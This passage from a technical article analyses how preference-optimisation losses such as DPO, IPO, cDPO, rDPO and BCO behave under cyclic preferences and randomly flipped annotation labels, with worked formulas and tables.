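Three comparisons can also form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Azar and colleagues mention this dataset but don't pursue it. In a cycle, raising one margin lowers another, and both losses are lowest when all three answers are equally likely. DPO's margins therefore grow without limit only when the labels don't contradict each other. Language-model datasets usually meet that condition, because when a prompt has only one labelled pair, nothing can contradict the label except what the model carries over from similar prompts.

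### Two examples that don't add up

The paper's next simulation is supposed to show the reverse problem, in which DPO eliminates an answer that never wins. This could matter more in practice than the problem with an answer that always wins, since most answers in a small dataset appear only once or twice. The general argument is sound, because if an answer appears only as the loser, DPO can always reduce its loss by making that answer less likely.

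However, D3, the dataset the paper prints for this simulation, doesn't contain such an answer. It consists of two comparisons, a beats b and b beats a, and doesn't include c. On these data, both losses are lowest when a and b have equal probability, as they already do under the uniform reference policy. Neither loss constrains the probability of c. The preprint by Azar and colleagues prints the same two comparisons, so the problem predates the conference version.

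A misprint seems the most likely explanation. According to the text, the dataset has two comparisons and none between a and c, which would fit "a beats b, b beats c". On those data, c only loses, so DPO would drive its probability to zero at any β. IPO would reach its target of 1/(2β) on both pairs, giving c a probability of about 0.19 at β = 1. That matches the reported result, in which IPO lowers the probability of c gradually as β falls.

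The other puzzling example, which Azar and colleagues added in the conference version, has four answers and a uniform reference policy. Each entry in the table gives the probability that the row's answer beats the column's answer. The first three answers form a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model can't fit these preferences exactly.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
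| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

The paper reports that at β = 0.1 IPO picks y4, which beats every other answer, while DPO picks y1. It attributes DPO's choice to the 0.99 in the first row, whose log-odds are very large.

IPO's choice is easy to confirm. The row totals divided by four are the win probabilities w, and the formula gives y4 about 78 per cent of the probability. DPO's choice is harder to explain. Suppose that the dataset samples all pairs equally often. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero for answer i gives

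sum over j of σ(s_i − s_j) = sum over j of p(i ≻ j),

where s_i is β times the log of the policy's probability for answer i divided by the reference policy's. The left side grows with s_i, so the answer with the highest row total gets the highest score. That is y4, at every β. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum gives y4 more than 99 per cent of the probability. Even a preference of 1 for y1 over y2 would raise y1's total only to 2.00, well short of 2.75.

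The result also doesn't follow from the log-odds version of the general objective, which differs from DPO when the Bradley-Terry model fails. Under that objective, y4's average log-odds are 0.82 and y1's are 0.60, so y4 again ranks higher. The paper also reports that DPO fails to return to the reference policy in this example as β grows. But every preference in the table lies strictly between 0 and 1, and according to Hu and colleagues' result, DPO's optimum does return in that case.

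Uneven sampling might explain DPO's choice. If the comparison of y1 with y2 appeared far more often than all the others, the DPO fit would put y1 narrowly ahead of y4. A small random sample could also distort the result. The paper doesn't say how it sampled the pairs and provides no source code, so this example is weak evidence that DPO picks worse answers than IPO. The case against DPO on pairs labelled only once doesn't depend on this example.

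The four answers do illustrate a drawback of IPO, which is that its optimum depends on which answers the dataset happens to compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence using IPO's exact solution. If 60 per cent of the answers drawn from µ were y2, with the rest split equally among the other three, y1 would have the highest win probability, because it almost always beats y2. IPO would then rank y1 first, although most people prefer y4 to y1. DPO's optimum doesn't depend on µ in this way when the Bradley-Terry model holds, because µ contributes only a constant to the objective.

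### One target for every pair

When each pair has only one label, IPO sets the same target whether the rejected answer contains a dangerous error or is slightly too long. The average target reflects the strength of the preference only when a pair has many labels, as the earlier table shows. DPO sets no target for a pair with one label, which gives it some flexibility. If many similar pairs favour the same kind of answer, the model can build up a large margin on them, while conflicting pairs limit each other's margins. IPO would pull the margins on the consistent pairs back towards 1/(2β), even when there is good evidence for a larger margin.

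If annotators also record how much better the chosen answer is, a developer could use that rating to set each pair's target. However, the rating is a second label that can be wrong.

Hu and colleagues raise a related objection to both DPO and IPO. Suppose the reference policy already matches people's preferences on some prompts but is far off on others. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that any loss in a broad family that includes both must make the policy worse on the good prompts if it improves it on the bad ones. These losses regularise every prompt in the same way, whether or not the reference policy needs correcting there.

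For example, if 80 per cent of people prefer the first answer in a pair, and the reference policy already makes it four times as likely as the second, Hu and colleagues would consider that ratio ideal. With β = 0.1 and unlimited labels, IPO still adds a margin of 3, which raises the ratio from 4 to about 80, while DPO raises it to about 4 million.

This would be harmful if the aim is for the model to reproduce the range of human preferences, but it might not matter if the aim is to give the more popular answer as often as possible. The theorem also shows only that some loss of quality must occur on the good prompts, not that the loss is large. In the example, IPO moves the policy far less than DPO does.

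### Control of ratios but not of probabilities

The margin h depends on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves the IPO loss unchanged. Both updates in the earlier worked pair end at a margin of 5, which gives an IPO loss of zero at β = 0.1. One of them lowered the probability of both answers, and the loss doesn't determine which other answers gained it.

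Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue on these grounds that IPO's KL regularisation fails in most real datasets. The loss keeps the ratio of two answers' probabilities near its reference value but not the probability of either answer, and it usually has many optimal policies. Azar and colleagues give an example in their appendix in which µ only ever produces two of three possible answers. Any policy with the right ratio between those two is then optimal, however much probability it gives to the third. Their uniqueness theorem excludes this case by requiring µ to cover everything the reference policy can produce, which no finite dataset of long answers comes close to doing.

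DPO has the same weakness. *C2-DPO* (2025) derives the DPO loss from a problem in which the KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, and finds that this favours policies that make those answers less likely. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer DPO to IPO, but it weakens the claim that IPO always keeps the policy near the reference. IPO sets a finite target for the margin on each recorded pair, and the rest of the policy depends on how the model generalises.

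Jiang and colleagues add a separate term that rewards the policy for keeping the original fine-tuning examples likely. Their Mistral-7B models lost accuracy on unrelated mathematics problems after DPO or IPO but largely kept it with this method. The method also changes the preference loss, so the added term may not explain all of the improvement.

Calandriello and colleagues instead change the data, with an online version of IPO that draws both answers from the current policy and uses a trained preference model to label them. If the policy starts to favour an answer outside the original dataset, that answer appears in the comparisons. This changes the problem being solved, because the policy is now compared with itself rather than with a fixed µ. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy would do better against it after the KL penalties. However, the preference model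 can reproduce errors in the labels it was trained on.

### Rankings that IPO leaves in place

IPO's target applies to the change from the reference policy, so a policy can meet the target exactly and still prefer the rejected answer. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that this happens whenever the reference policy's log-ratio of chosen to rejected is below −1/(2β). Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −30. At β = 0.1, IPO raises the log-ratio only from −10 to −5, which leaves the rejected answer about 150 times more likely than the chosen one. This pair would still count as correct in preference accuracy, because h is positive.

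Training DPO to its optimum on a pair labelled once would eventually reverse any such ranking, because its margin has no limit. In the same example, the DPO loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the ranking reverses, and the Pythia experiment suggests that ordinary training seldom gets that far on misranked pairs. Even at its optimum, IPO can't reverse the ranking when the gap is too large. The ceiling on h that prevents the reversal also protects against misleading labels, so a developer can't remove it for every pair without losing some of that protection. Lowering β to 0.05 would raise the target to 10, enough to make the two answers equally likely, but it would also double the target on every other pair.

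Misranked pairs are common. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that 14 open models gave the chosen answer in Anthropic's test data a higher probability than the rejected one in only 45 to 47 per cent of pairs. These figures exaggerate the number of mistakes that need fixing, because annotators often choose the longer answer, and a longer answer tends to have a lower probability because its probability is a product of more terms. After an adjustment for length, the figures rose to between 49 and 53 per cent.

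Reversing more rankings doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In the same study, the share of correctly ranked pairs and the win rate rose together early in DPO training. Later, as the model moved further from the reference policy, the share kept rising but the win rate fell.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues suggest setting the target separately for each pair, according to how strongly the reference policy favours the rejected answer. This would let IPO correct large errors without raising the target for every pair. The risk with noisy labels is that when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer, the label may be wrong rather than the policy. The method would then set its largest targets on some of the least trustworthy pairs.

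## Theory: what flipped labels do to DPO, IPO and the noise-corrected losses

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a random error then reverses each recorded label with probability ε, whatever the pair contains. The share of recorded labels that favour A is

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Random flips therefore multiply every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2, 60 per cent support becomes 56 per cent, just as 90 became 74 in the earlier example. The majority preference stays the same while ε is below one half. The effect on the trained policy depends on how each loss converts a preference into a margin.

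### Under IPO, flips act like a larger β

Azar and colleagues don't analyse flipped labels, so the derivation that follows is original, but it needs only their objective for IPO. With noisy labels, p̃ takes the place of p, and the objective becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε) × [average of p(y ≻ y′) − (β / (1 − 2ε)) × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)].

The constant ε and the positive factor in front of the brackets don't affect which policy is best. The brackets contain the clean IPO objective with β/(1 − 2ε) in place of β. With unlimited data, training on noisy labels at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 leads to the same policy as training on clean labels at β = 0.167.

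The equivalence also holds for the loss that developers train on. If a label is +1 when it favours the first answer and −1 otherwise, the IPO loss on a pair is (h − label/(2β))², which expands to h² − h × label/β plus a constant. Flips multiply the expected value of the term h × label/β by 1 − 2ε, and dividing β by 1 − 2ε has the same effect. The expected noisy loss and the clean loss at the larger β therefore differ only by a constant, so they have the same expected gradient at every policy, for any network and any way of choosing the pairs.

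Uniform flips thus only strengthen IPO's regularisation, and a developer can undo that by lowering β. If β = 0.1 is right for clean labels, β = 0.06 is right when a fifth of the labels are flipped. A developer who tunes β on held-out data can make this correction without knowing ε.

Lowering β corrects the average target but does not remove the scatter around it. At β = 0.06, each label sets a target of 8.3 or −8.3. If everyone prefers A, clean labels at β = 0.1 all give a target of 5, while noisy labels at β = 0.06 give targets that average 5 with a standard deviation of 6.7. Only more labels, on the same pair or similar ones, can average out that scatter.

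### Under DPO, the log-odds stop adding up

DPO's best margin, by contrast, is the log-odds of the observed preference divided by β, and flips shrink it by a proportion that varies with p. At ε = 0.2, they cut the log-odds by 41 per cent when p = 0.6, by 46 per cent when p = 0.8 and by 71 per cent when p = 0.99. A smaller β could restore any one of these margins but not all three. For close pairs, DPO responds to flips much as IPO does, with a reduction near 2ε, because log-odds are almost linear in p around one half.

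The difference is greatest on a pair where everyone prefers A. The table gives the best margin for such a pair, calculated from the two formulas at β = 0.1 with unlimited noisy labels.

| Flip rate ε | Labels favouring A | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | infinite | 5 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 22.0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 4.1 | 1 |

DPO has no finite target when a pair's labels are unanimous. A few random errors give it one, but only if the pair has many labels, and that target depends on the annotation error rate as well as on people's preferences.

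Chowdhury and colleagues point out that flips change the log-odds. Flips also generally make the preferences inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. If, for example, 90 per cent of people prefer a to b and 90 per cent prefer b to c, the model implies that 98.8 per cent prefer a to c. With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the three recorded shares become 82, 82 and 89 per cent. Scores that fit the first two shares would predict 95.4 per cent for the third, so no set of scores fits all three, and DPO can fit them only approximately.

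With flipped labels, DPO still puts the answers in the right order if the dataset compares every pair equally often, because it then ranks them by their total share of wins. With uneven comparisons the order can change. Suppose four answers have true Bradley-Terry scores of 4.5 (a), 4 (b), 2 (m) and 0 (z), and the dataset compares only a with z, b with m, and m with z. With clean labels, DPO recovers all four scores. At a flip rate of ε = 0.1, a's recorded share of wins against z cannot exceed 90 per cent, and its fitted lead over z falls from 4.5 to 2.1. The lead of b over z falls only from 4 to 2.8, because it is the sum of two smaller gaps, b over m and m over z, which flips shrink less. DPO therefore ranks b above a, even with unlimited labels and a constant flip rate.

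IPO offers no protection in this example. It ranks b above a even when the labels are clean, because it caps each step's margin and these pairs aren't independent samples from one distribution. Since most prompts in a preference dataset have a single pair, such chains could form only if the model generalizes from one prompt to another.

### Smoothing the labels: cDPO

If the flip rate is known, the loss can include it. The probability that a recorded label favours the answer it does is (1 − ε)σ(βh) + εσ(−βh), where h is the margin of the recorded choice. The exact-likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of this expression, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. Conservative DPO, from Mitchell's 2023 note "A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO", averages two logarithms instead:

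cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh).

Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO from the exact likelihood using Jensen's inequality. The average of the two losses is never lower than the loss of the averaged probability, so cDPO is an upper bound on the exact-likelihood loss. It is also a form of label smoothing, an older technique that trains a classifier on a label of, say, 0.9 instead of 1.

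Since −log σ(−βh) equals −log σ(βh) + βh, the formula simplifies to

cDPO loss = DPO loss + εβh.

The added term has a constant gradient that pushes the margin down. It cancels DPO's gradient where σ(−βh) = ε, which gives a target margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε]/β. At β = 0.1 the targets are 22.0, 13.9 and 4.1 for ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which match DPO's column of the table. Given one label for a pair, cDPO trains as if many annotators had judged the pair and a fraction 1 − ε of them had chosen that label.

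*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO has the same target for every pair, βh = ½. In DPO's terms, that is a predicted preference of 62 per cent. cDPO has this target for a single label when ε, the assumed share of wrong labels, is about 0.38.

When a pair has many labels, the recorded labels already contain the flips, and cDPO mixes in the same share of reversals again. If everyone prefers A and ε = 0.2, 80 per cent of the recorded labels favour A, and cDPO's smoothing reduces this to 68 per cent. The resulting margin is 7.5, against 13.9 for plain DPO on the same labels. cDPO limits how far one label can move the policy, but it shrinks the margin further than the flips already do.

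The exact-likelihood loss doesn't have this problem. It is lowest when the predicted share of recorded labels matches the observed share, which happens when σ(βh) = p. Xu and colleagues prove that it has the same minimiser on noisy data as DPO on clean data, if the flip probabilities are correct. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both losses as biased because neither equals the clean DPO loss on average. For the exact-likelihood loss, this bias changes the value of the loss but not the policy that minimises it.

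### Correcting the loss on average: rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss whose average over random flips is exactly the clean DPO loss. Write ℓ(h) for the DPO loss, −log σ(βh). Their loss for a recorded label is

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(h) − ε ℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

To check that it is unbiased, let h be the margin of the answer that the annotator truly preferred. The label records that choice with probability 1 − ε and reverses it with probability ε. The average rDPO loss is therefore

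[(1 − ε)² ℓ(h) − (1 − ε)ε ℓ(−h) + ε(1 − ε) ℓ(−h) − ε² ℓ(h)] / (1 − 2ε).

The two middle terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, which leaves ℓ(h). For the worked pair with h = 5 and β = 0.1, the clean loss is 0.47. At ε = 0.2, rDPO assigns a loss of 0.31 if the label is right and 1.14 if it is wrong. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, these losses average 0.47.

With unlimited labels, rDPO therefore has the same optimum on every pair as DPO trained on clean labels. When the clean labels for a pair all agree, that optimum is an infinite margin, so the correction removes the bias from flips but not DPO's tendency to overfit.

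By the same substitution as before,

rDPO loss = DPO loss − (ε / (1 − 2ε)) βh.

This term pushes the margin up, while the corresponding term in cDPO holds it down, so raising ε makes rDPO more aggressive and cDPO more cautious. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library describes a single setting, label_smoothing, that sets ε for both losses. It takes values between 0 and 0.5 and defaults to 0. At 0, both formulas reduce to plain DPO, so a developer who selects the "robust" loss type without setting a flip rate gets no correction.

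Chowdhury and colleagues compare the losses by their gradient weights, which are σ(−βh) for DPO, σ(−βh) − ε for cDPO and σ(−βh) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. They acknowledge that when a label is flipped, rDPO therefore pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction than DPO or cDPO does. But they argue that correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the larger weights move the policy in the right direction faster on average.

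Some of that speed may come from step size. Before training, h is zero on every pair, so each loss gives every pair the same weight. At ε = 0.2 that weight is 0.50 under DPO, 0.30 under cDPO and 0.83 under rDPO. The first update therefore points in the same direction for all three, and a higher learning rate would speed up DPO just as well. With an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients, the difference in size would largely disappear at first.

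When everyone prefers A in a pair but 20% of the labels are flipped (ε = 0.2), the average push to increase the margin h is σ(−βh) − 0.2 for DPO, σ(−βh) − 0.32 for cDPO and σ(−βh) for rDPO. At β = 0.1, this push falls to zero at a margin of 13.9 for DPO and 7.5 for cDPO, but never for rDPO.

The correction also makes the loss noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues report a variance that stays bounded for every ε below one half, but they calculate it before dividing the loss by 1 − 2ε. The unbiased loss, which includes that division, has a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)) × β|h| / (1 − 2ε) on a pair with a known true label. At βh = 2, this is 0.75 when ε = 0.1 and 4.9 when ε = 0.4. Their bound on the policy's error also contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ε).

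### The same correction for the square loss

The proof that rDPO is unbiased doesn't use the form of ℓ, so the correction works for other losses too. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest robust versions of IPO and of a loss for ranking several answers. For IPO, write t for the target 1/(2β). Expanding the squares gives

[(1 − ε)(h − t)² − ε(h + t)²] / (1 − 2ε) = (h − t/(1 − 2ε))² + constant.

This is ordinary IPO with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the formula. Debiased IPO is therefore no improvement on IPO with a well-tuned β, and comparing the two at the same β mostly measures the effect of changing β.

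*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also describes a conservative IPO, which, like cDPO, averages the losses for the two possible labels. If all pairs have the same flip rate, then by the same algebra this is ordinary IPO with β divided by 1 − 2ε. It differs from IPO only with soft labels, which estimate the share of people who prefer each answer and so can set a separate target for each pair.

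*Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to a variant of DPO that scores each segment of an answer separately. The printed formula subtracts the same loss it adds, so the correction cancels and leaves the original loss. The subtracted term should have the two answers swapped.

### One label per pair

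Unbiasedness is a property of the average over many labels, but most pairs have only one label. The table compares the margins that minimise each loss on a pair where 80 per cent of people prefer A, with ε = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Unlimited clean labels would give margins of 13.9 for DPO and 3.0 for IPO. The middle column assumes that the single label favours A; if it favoured B, the margins in that column would have the opposite sign.

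| Loss | One label | Unlimited noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | 7.5 |
| cDPO | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| Exact likelihood | infinite | 13.9 |
| rDPO | infinite | 13.9 |
| IPO | 5 | 1.8 |
| Debiased IPO | 8.3 | 3.0 |

The three infinite margins in the middle column differ in how strongly training pushes towards them. Under DPO and the exact likelihood, the loss levels off as h grows, and the gradient shrinks towards zero. Under rDPO, the gradient weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. The loss therefore falls towards minus infinity as h grows, so a model can always reduce it further by memorising individual pairs, including those with wrong labels.

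Collecting a few labels per pair doesn't solve this. If a share q of a pair's labels favour A, the rDPO loss is lowest where σ(βh) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When q exceeds 1 − ε, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so no margin satisfies the equation and the loss again has no minimum. With ε = 0.2 and nine labels out of ten for A, the formula gives a preference of 117 per cent. If everyone truly prefers A, at least nine of ten labels will favour A about 38 per cent of the time at this noise rate.

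Chowdhury and colleagues rule out runaway margins by assuming that the policy's parameters and outputs are bounded. In a real run, margins are also limited because training stops after a set number of steps, and because training on correct labels for similar pairs counteracts a wrong label through the shared network. rDPO did well in their test on film reviews with 40 per cent of labels flipped, so an unbounded loss need not ruin a short run. The risk should grow with longer training and with models large enough to fit each pair separately.

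### How hard a wrong label pulls

A flipped label does the most harm when the model has already learned the correct ranking, because training on it then works against what the model learned from the other labels. The margin h, measured in favour of the recorded choice, is then negative. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, relative to its size at the start of training.

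| h | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | IPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| −20 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| −50 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 11 | 0.07 |

DPO's weight can't exceed 1, so its pull is never more than twice its starting value. IPO's gradient, which *3D-Properties* (2024) writes out in full, grows without limit as h moves away from the target. This is why classical statistics regards squared error as sensitive to outliers. One observation far from the fitted value can outweigh many that agree with it.

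Under IPO, a wrong label can't set a target margin beyond 1/(2β), but its pull has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that IPO is more robust to noisy labels because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence, which is true only of the target. In practice, the target helps limit the pull. If the correctly labelled pairs have brought the margin to their target of 5, the margin for a flipped pair is −5, and its pull is only twice what it was initially. DPO's pull can also reach at most twice its initial value. IPO's pull becomes much larger only if the policy has moved well past its targets, which is most likely with long answers, because small changes in probability add up over many words.

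In robust statistics, a loss is redescending if an observation's influence eventually shrinks toward zero as the observation moves further from the model. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that DPO lacks this property, and attributes this to the KL divergence that DPO implicitly minimizes when fitting its model to the labels. The paper proposes Hölder-DPO, which uses a more robust divergence so that the influence of extreme mislabelled pairs shrinks toward zero.

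No convex loss can pull less on a label as the model contradicts it more strongly. Tang and colleagues treat DPO and IPO as members of a family of convex functions of the margin h. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so the pull on a contradicted label can only grow or stay constant as h becomes more negative. The same holds for cDPO and rDPO, because they add a term proportional to h to the DPO loss, which leaves it convex. The exact-likelihood loss isn't convex, and its pull weakens, as the last column of the table shows.

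The drawback is that when the policy has confidently learned a mistake, the loss also reduces the influence of the correct labels that contradict it. The result therefore depends heavily on whether early training ranks most pairs correctly.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) avoids estimating ε by using symmetric losses, for which ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) is the same for every h. The average of such a loss under random flips is (1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h), which equals (1 − 2ε)ℓ(h) plus a constant, so flips don't move the minimum. The function σ(−βh) is symmetric because σ(βh) and σ(−βh) add up to 1, but DPO's logistic loss and IPO's square loss aren't. The drawback of σ(−βh) is that the best margin is infinite on any pair with a majority, however slim, so training can recover which answer more people prefer but not how large the majority is.

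### Ambiguous pairs

The formula for noisy labels gives p̃ = ½ if the flip rate ε is ½, whatever the true preference, or if people are evenly split, whatever the flip rate. An ambiguous pair therefore looks the same as a pair with completely random labels. The corrected losses can represent an ambiguous pair by setting its ε to ½, and they then treat it in three different ways.

- cDPO becomes ½[ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h)], which is lowest at h = 0. It holds the pair at the reference policy's ratio.
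- The exact-likelihood loss becomes constant and has no gradient, so training ignores the pair, as in the method of Xu and colleagues. Luo and colleagues treat ties the same way.
- rDPO divides by zero. Without the division, its loss is −½βh, a constant push towards whichever answer the label happened to favour.

The first two treatments can lead to different policies. When training on other prompts changes the model's preference between the two answers, cDPO's loss on the pair opposes the change, while the exact likelihood does not. Neither treatment makes the two answers equally likely. In the worked pair, h = 0 would leave the rejected answer about seven times more likely than the chosen one. If a developer wants the model to give both answers equally often because people are evenly divided, the reference policy must already do so.

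All of this assumes that someone has identified the ambiguous pair. If no one has and the pair has only one label, that label is equally likely to favour either response, so DPO and IPO move the margin in a random direction. Over many similar pairs, these errors cancel only to the extent that the model generalises instead of memorising each label.

### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Flips are equivalent to a larger β only if they shrink every preference by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. If the flip rate varies with the pair, so does the factor, and no single β can undo the shrinkage for every pair.

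Flipped labels can also change the order of the answers, even if every flip rate is below one half. In an invented example, 60 per cent of people prefer a to b, 80 per cent prefer b to c, and 86 per cent prefer a to c. These preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Answer a is long and technical, so annotators mislabel 30 per cent of the comparisons that involve it, but none of those between b and c. The dataset compares all pairs equally often, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 0.1.

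| | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring a over b | 60% | 54% |
| Labels favouring a over c | 86% | 64% |
| Labels favouring b over c | 80% | 80% |
| IPO margin of a over b | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| DPO margin of a over b | 4.1 | −1.1 |

Both losses now rank b first, although most recorded labels still favour a over b. The errors remove many of a's wins against c but none of b's. Changing β would make the wrong ranking weaker or stronger but wouldn't reverse it.

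Errors that favour one kind of answer can reverse the majority on a single pair. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) models label noise with a different flip rate for each direction. Suppose errors reverse 30 per cent of the labels that should favour the shorter answer and 10 per cent of those that should favour the longer one. If 60 per cent of people prefer the shorter answer, the share of labels in its favour is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46. Training with DPO, IPO, cDPO or rDPO would then teach the model to prefer the longer answer, whatever single flip rate the developer assumed.

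*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves that asymmetric noise is equivalent to symmetric noise in preference learning. This makes sense for a bias towards whichever answer appears first on the screen, because if the order is random, each answer benefits equally often and the two flip rates average out. Random ordering doesn't average out a bias towards length, because the longer answer is longer wherever it appears.

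Setting ε to the average flip rate can also cause problems. Suppose everyone agrees on 60 per cent of pairs, whose labels contain no errors, and the other 40 per cent have random labels. The average flip rate is then 20 per cent. With ε = 0.2, rDPO corrects the clean pairs for errors they don't contain, and its loss on them has no minimum even with unlimited labels. cDPO gives both kinds of pair a target of 13.9 after one label, although the random ones should stay at 0. Real errors cluster on close pairs, so this mixture probably resembles real data more than a constant flip rate does.

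A separate flip rate for each pair would solve these problems, but one label contains little information about whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on detecting flips when the true preferences are known and each label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. The best possible test then errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|βh|), where βh is the true log-odds. This error rate is 20 per cent when 80 per cent of people prefer the same response, and 1 per cent when 99 per cent do. Identifying every flipped label among n pairs requires log-odds on the order of log n. For a dataset of 170,000 pairs, log n is about 12, which corresponds to one dissenter in roughly 170,000 people.

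With a more realistic flip rate of 10 per cent, Bayes' rule shows when reversing a suspicious label is justified. If 99 per cent of people prefer A, a label for B is an error 92 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent prefer A, it is an error only 31 per cent of the time, so a method that reversed it would usually overwrite a sincere choice.

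## Theory: BCO and NCA, and what a wrong label does to them

DPO, IPO and their noise-corrected versions compute the loss for a pair from the margin h alone. BCO and NCA instead compute a separate loss for each answer from its implicit reward. If r_w is the chosen answer's reward and r_l is the rejected one's, then βh = r_w − r_l.

Neither loss was designed to handle wrong labels. Jung and colleagues built BCO for chat services, where users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers and seldom compare two. Chen and colleagues built NCA to train on numerical scores for any number of answers per prompt, and to stop the chosen answer's probability from falling during training.

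The "noise" in NCA's name comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed in 2010, according to *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012). *Variational Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2018) describes the method as training a classifier to tell real data from samples of a "noise" distribution that the researcher chooses. NCA uses the reference policy as that distribution, so its noise is ordinary model answers, not mistaken labels.

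### Why BCO's loss is always above DPO's

BCO treats σ(r) as a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer is good. On a pair, the classifier's cross-entropy loss is

−log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l).

Since −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), this sum is the logarithm of a product:

(1 + e^(−r_w))(1 + e^(r_l)) = 1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l)) + [e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l)].

The DPO loss is the logarithm of the same expression without the terms in square brackets. Those terms are positive, so the classifier's loss is always higher. Training the classifier therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, which is why thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can replace comparisons.

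Jung and colleagues tighten the upper bound by subtracting a number δ from both rewards. DPO's loss doesn't change, and the bracket becomes e^(−(r_w − δ)) + e^(r_l − δ). The product of these two positive terms is e^(−(r_w − r_l)), which doesn't depend on δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at δ = (r_w + r_l)/2. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data has no pairs, so BCO sets δ halfway between the average reward of good answers and the average reward of bad ones, smoothed over recent batches.

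When the shift equals the midpoint of a pair's two rewards, the shifted rewards are βh/2 and −βh/2, and the BCO loss is −2 log σ(βh/2), which is twice the DPO loss with β halved. This result isn't in the paper, but it explains much of how flipped labels affect BCO.

### What the shift gives up

Without the shift, the classifier's loss depends on each answer's probability as well as on the ratio between the two. The shift removes most of the dependence on the individual probabilities. The table uses the pair from the first section, where two different updates gave the same DPO loss although one made both answers less likely. The BCO column uses the pair's own midpoint as δ.

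| State of the policy | r_w | r_l | DPO | Classifier, no shift | BCO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Chosen answer more likely | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.47 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Both answers less likely | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.47 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.32 |

In real training δ is an average over many prompts, so BCO resists a fall in the rewards of both answers on one prompt if the rewards on other prompts don't change. If rewards fall on every prompt at once, δ falls with them and BCO doesn't resist the drop.

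Jung and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage. For answers sampled from the reference policy, the average implicit reward equals −β × KL(reference policy ‖ policy), so it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference policy. An unshifted classifier keeps the average near zero, which keeps the two policies close together. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, a preference dataset, BCO and DPO diverged from the reference policy by similar, fairly large amounts. The unshifted classifier stayed much closer to it, as did KTO, an earlier method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

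Chen and colleagues, by contrast, treat falling probabilities as a defect, at least for the chosen answer. The two positions are compatible. Although the average reward has to fall, the chosen answer's reward can still rise if the rejected answer's falls by more, as in NCA's targets.

### When good and bad answers come from different prompts

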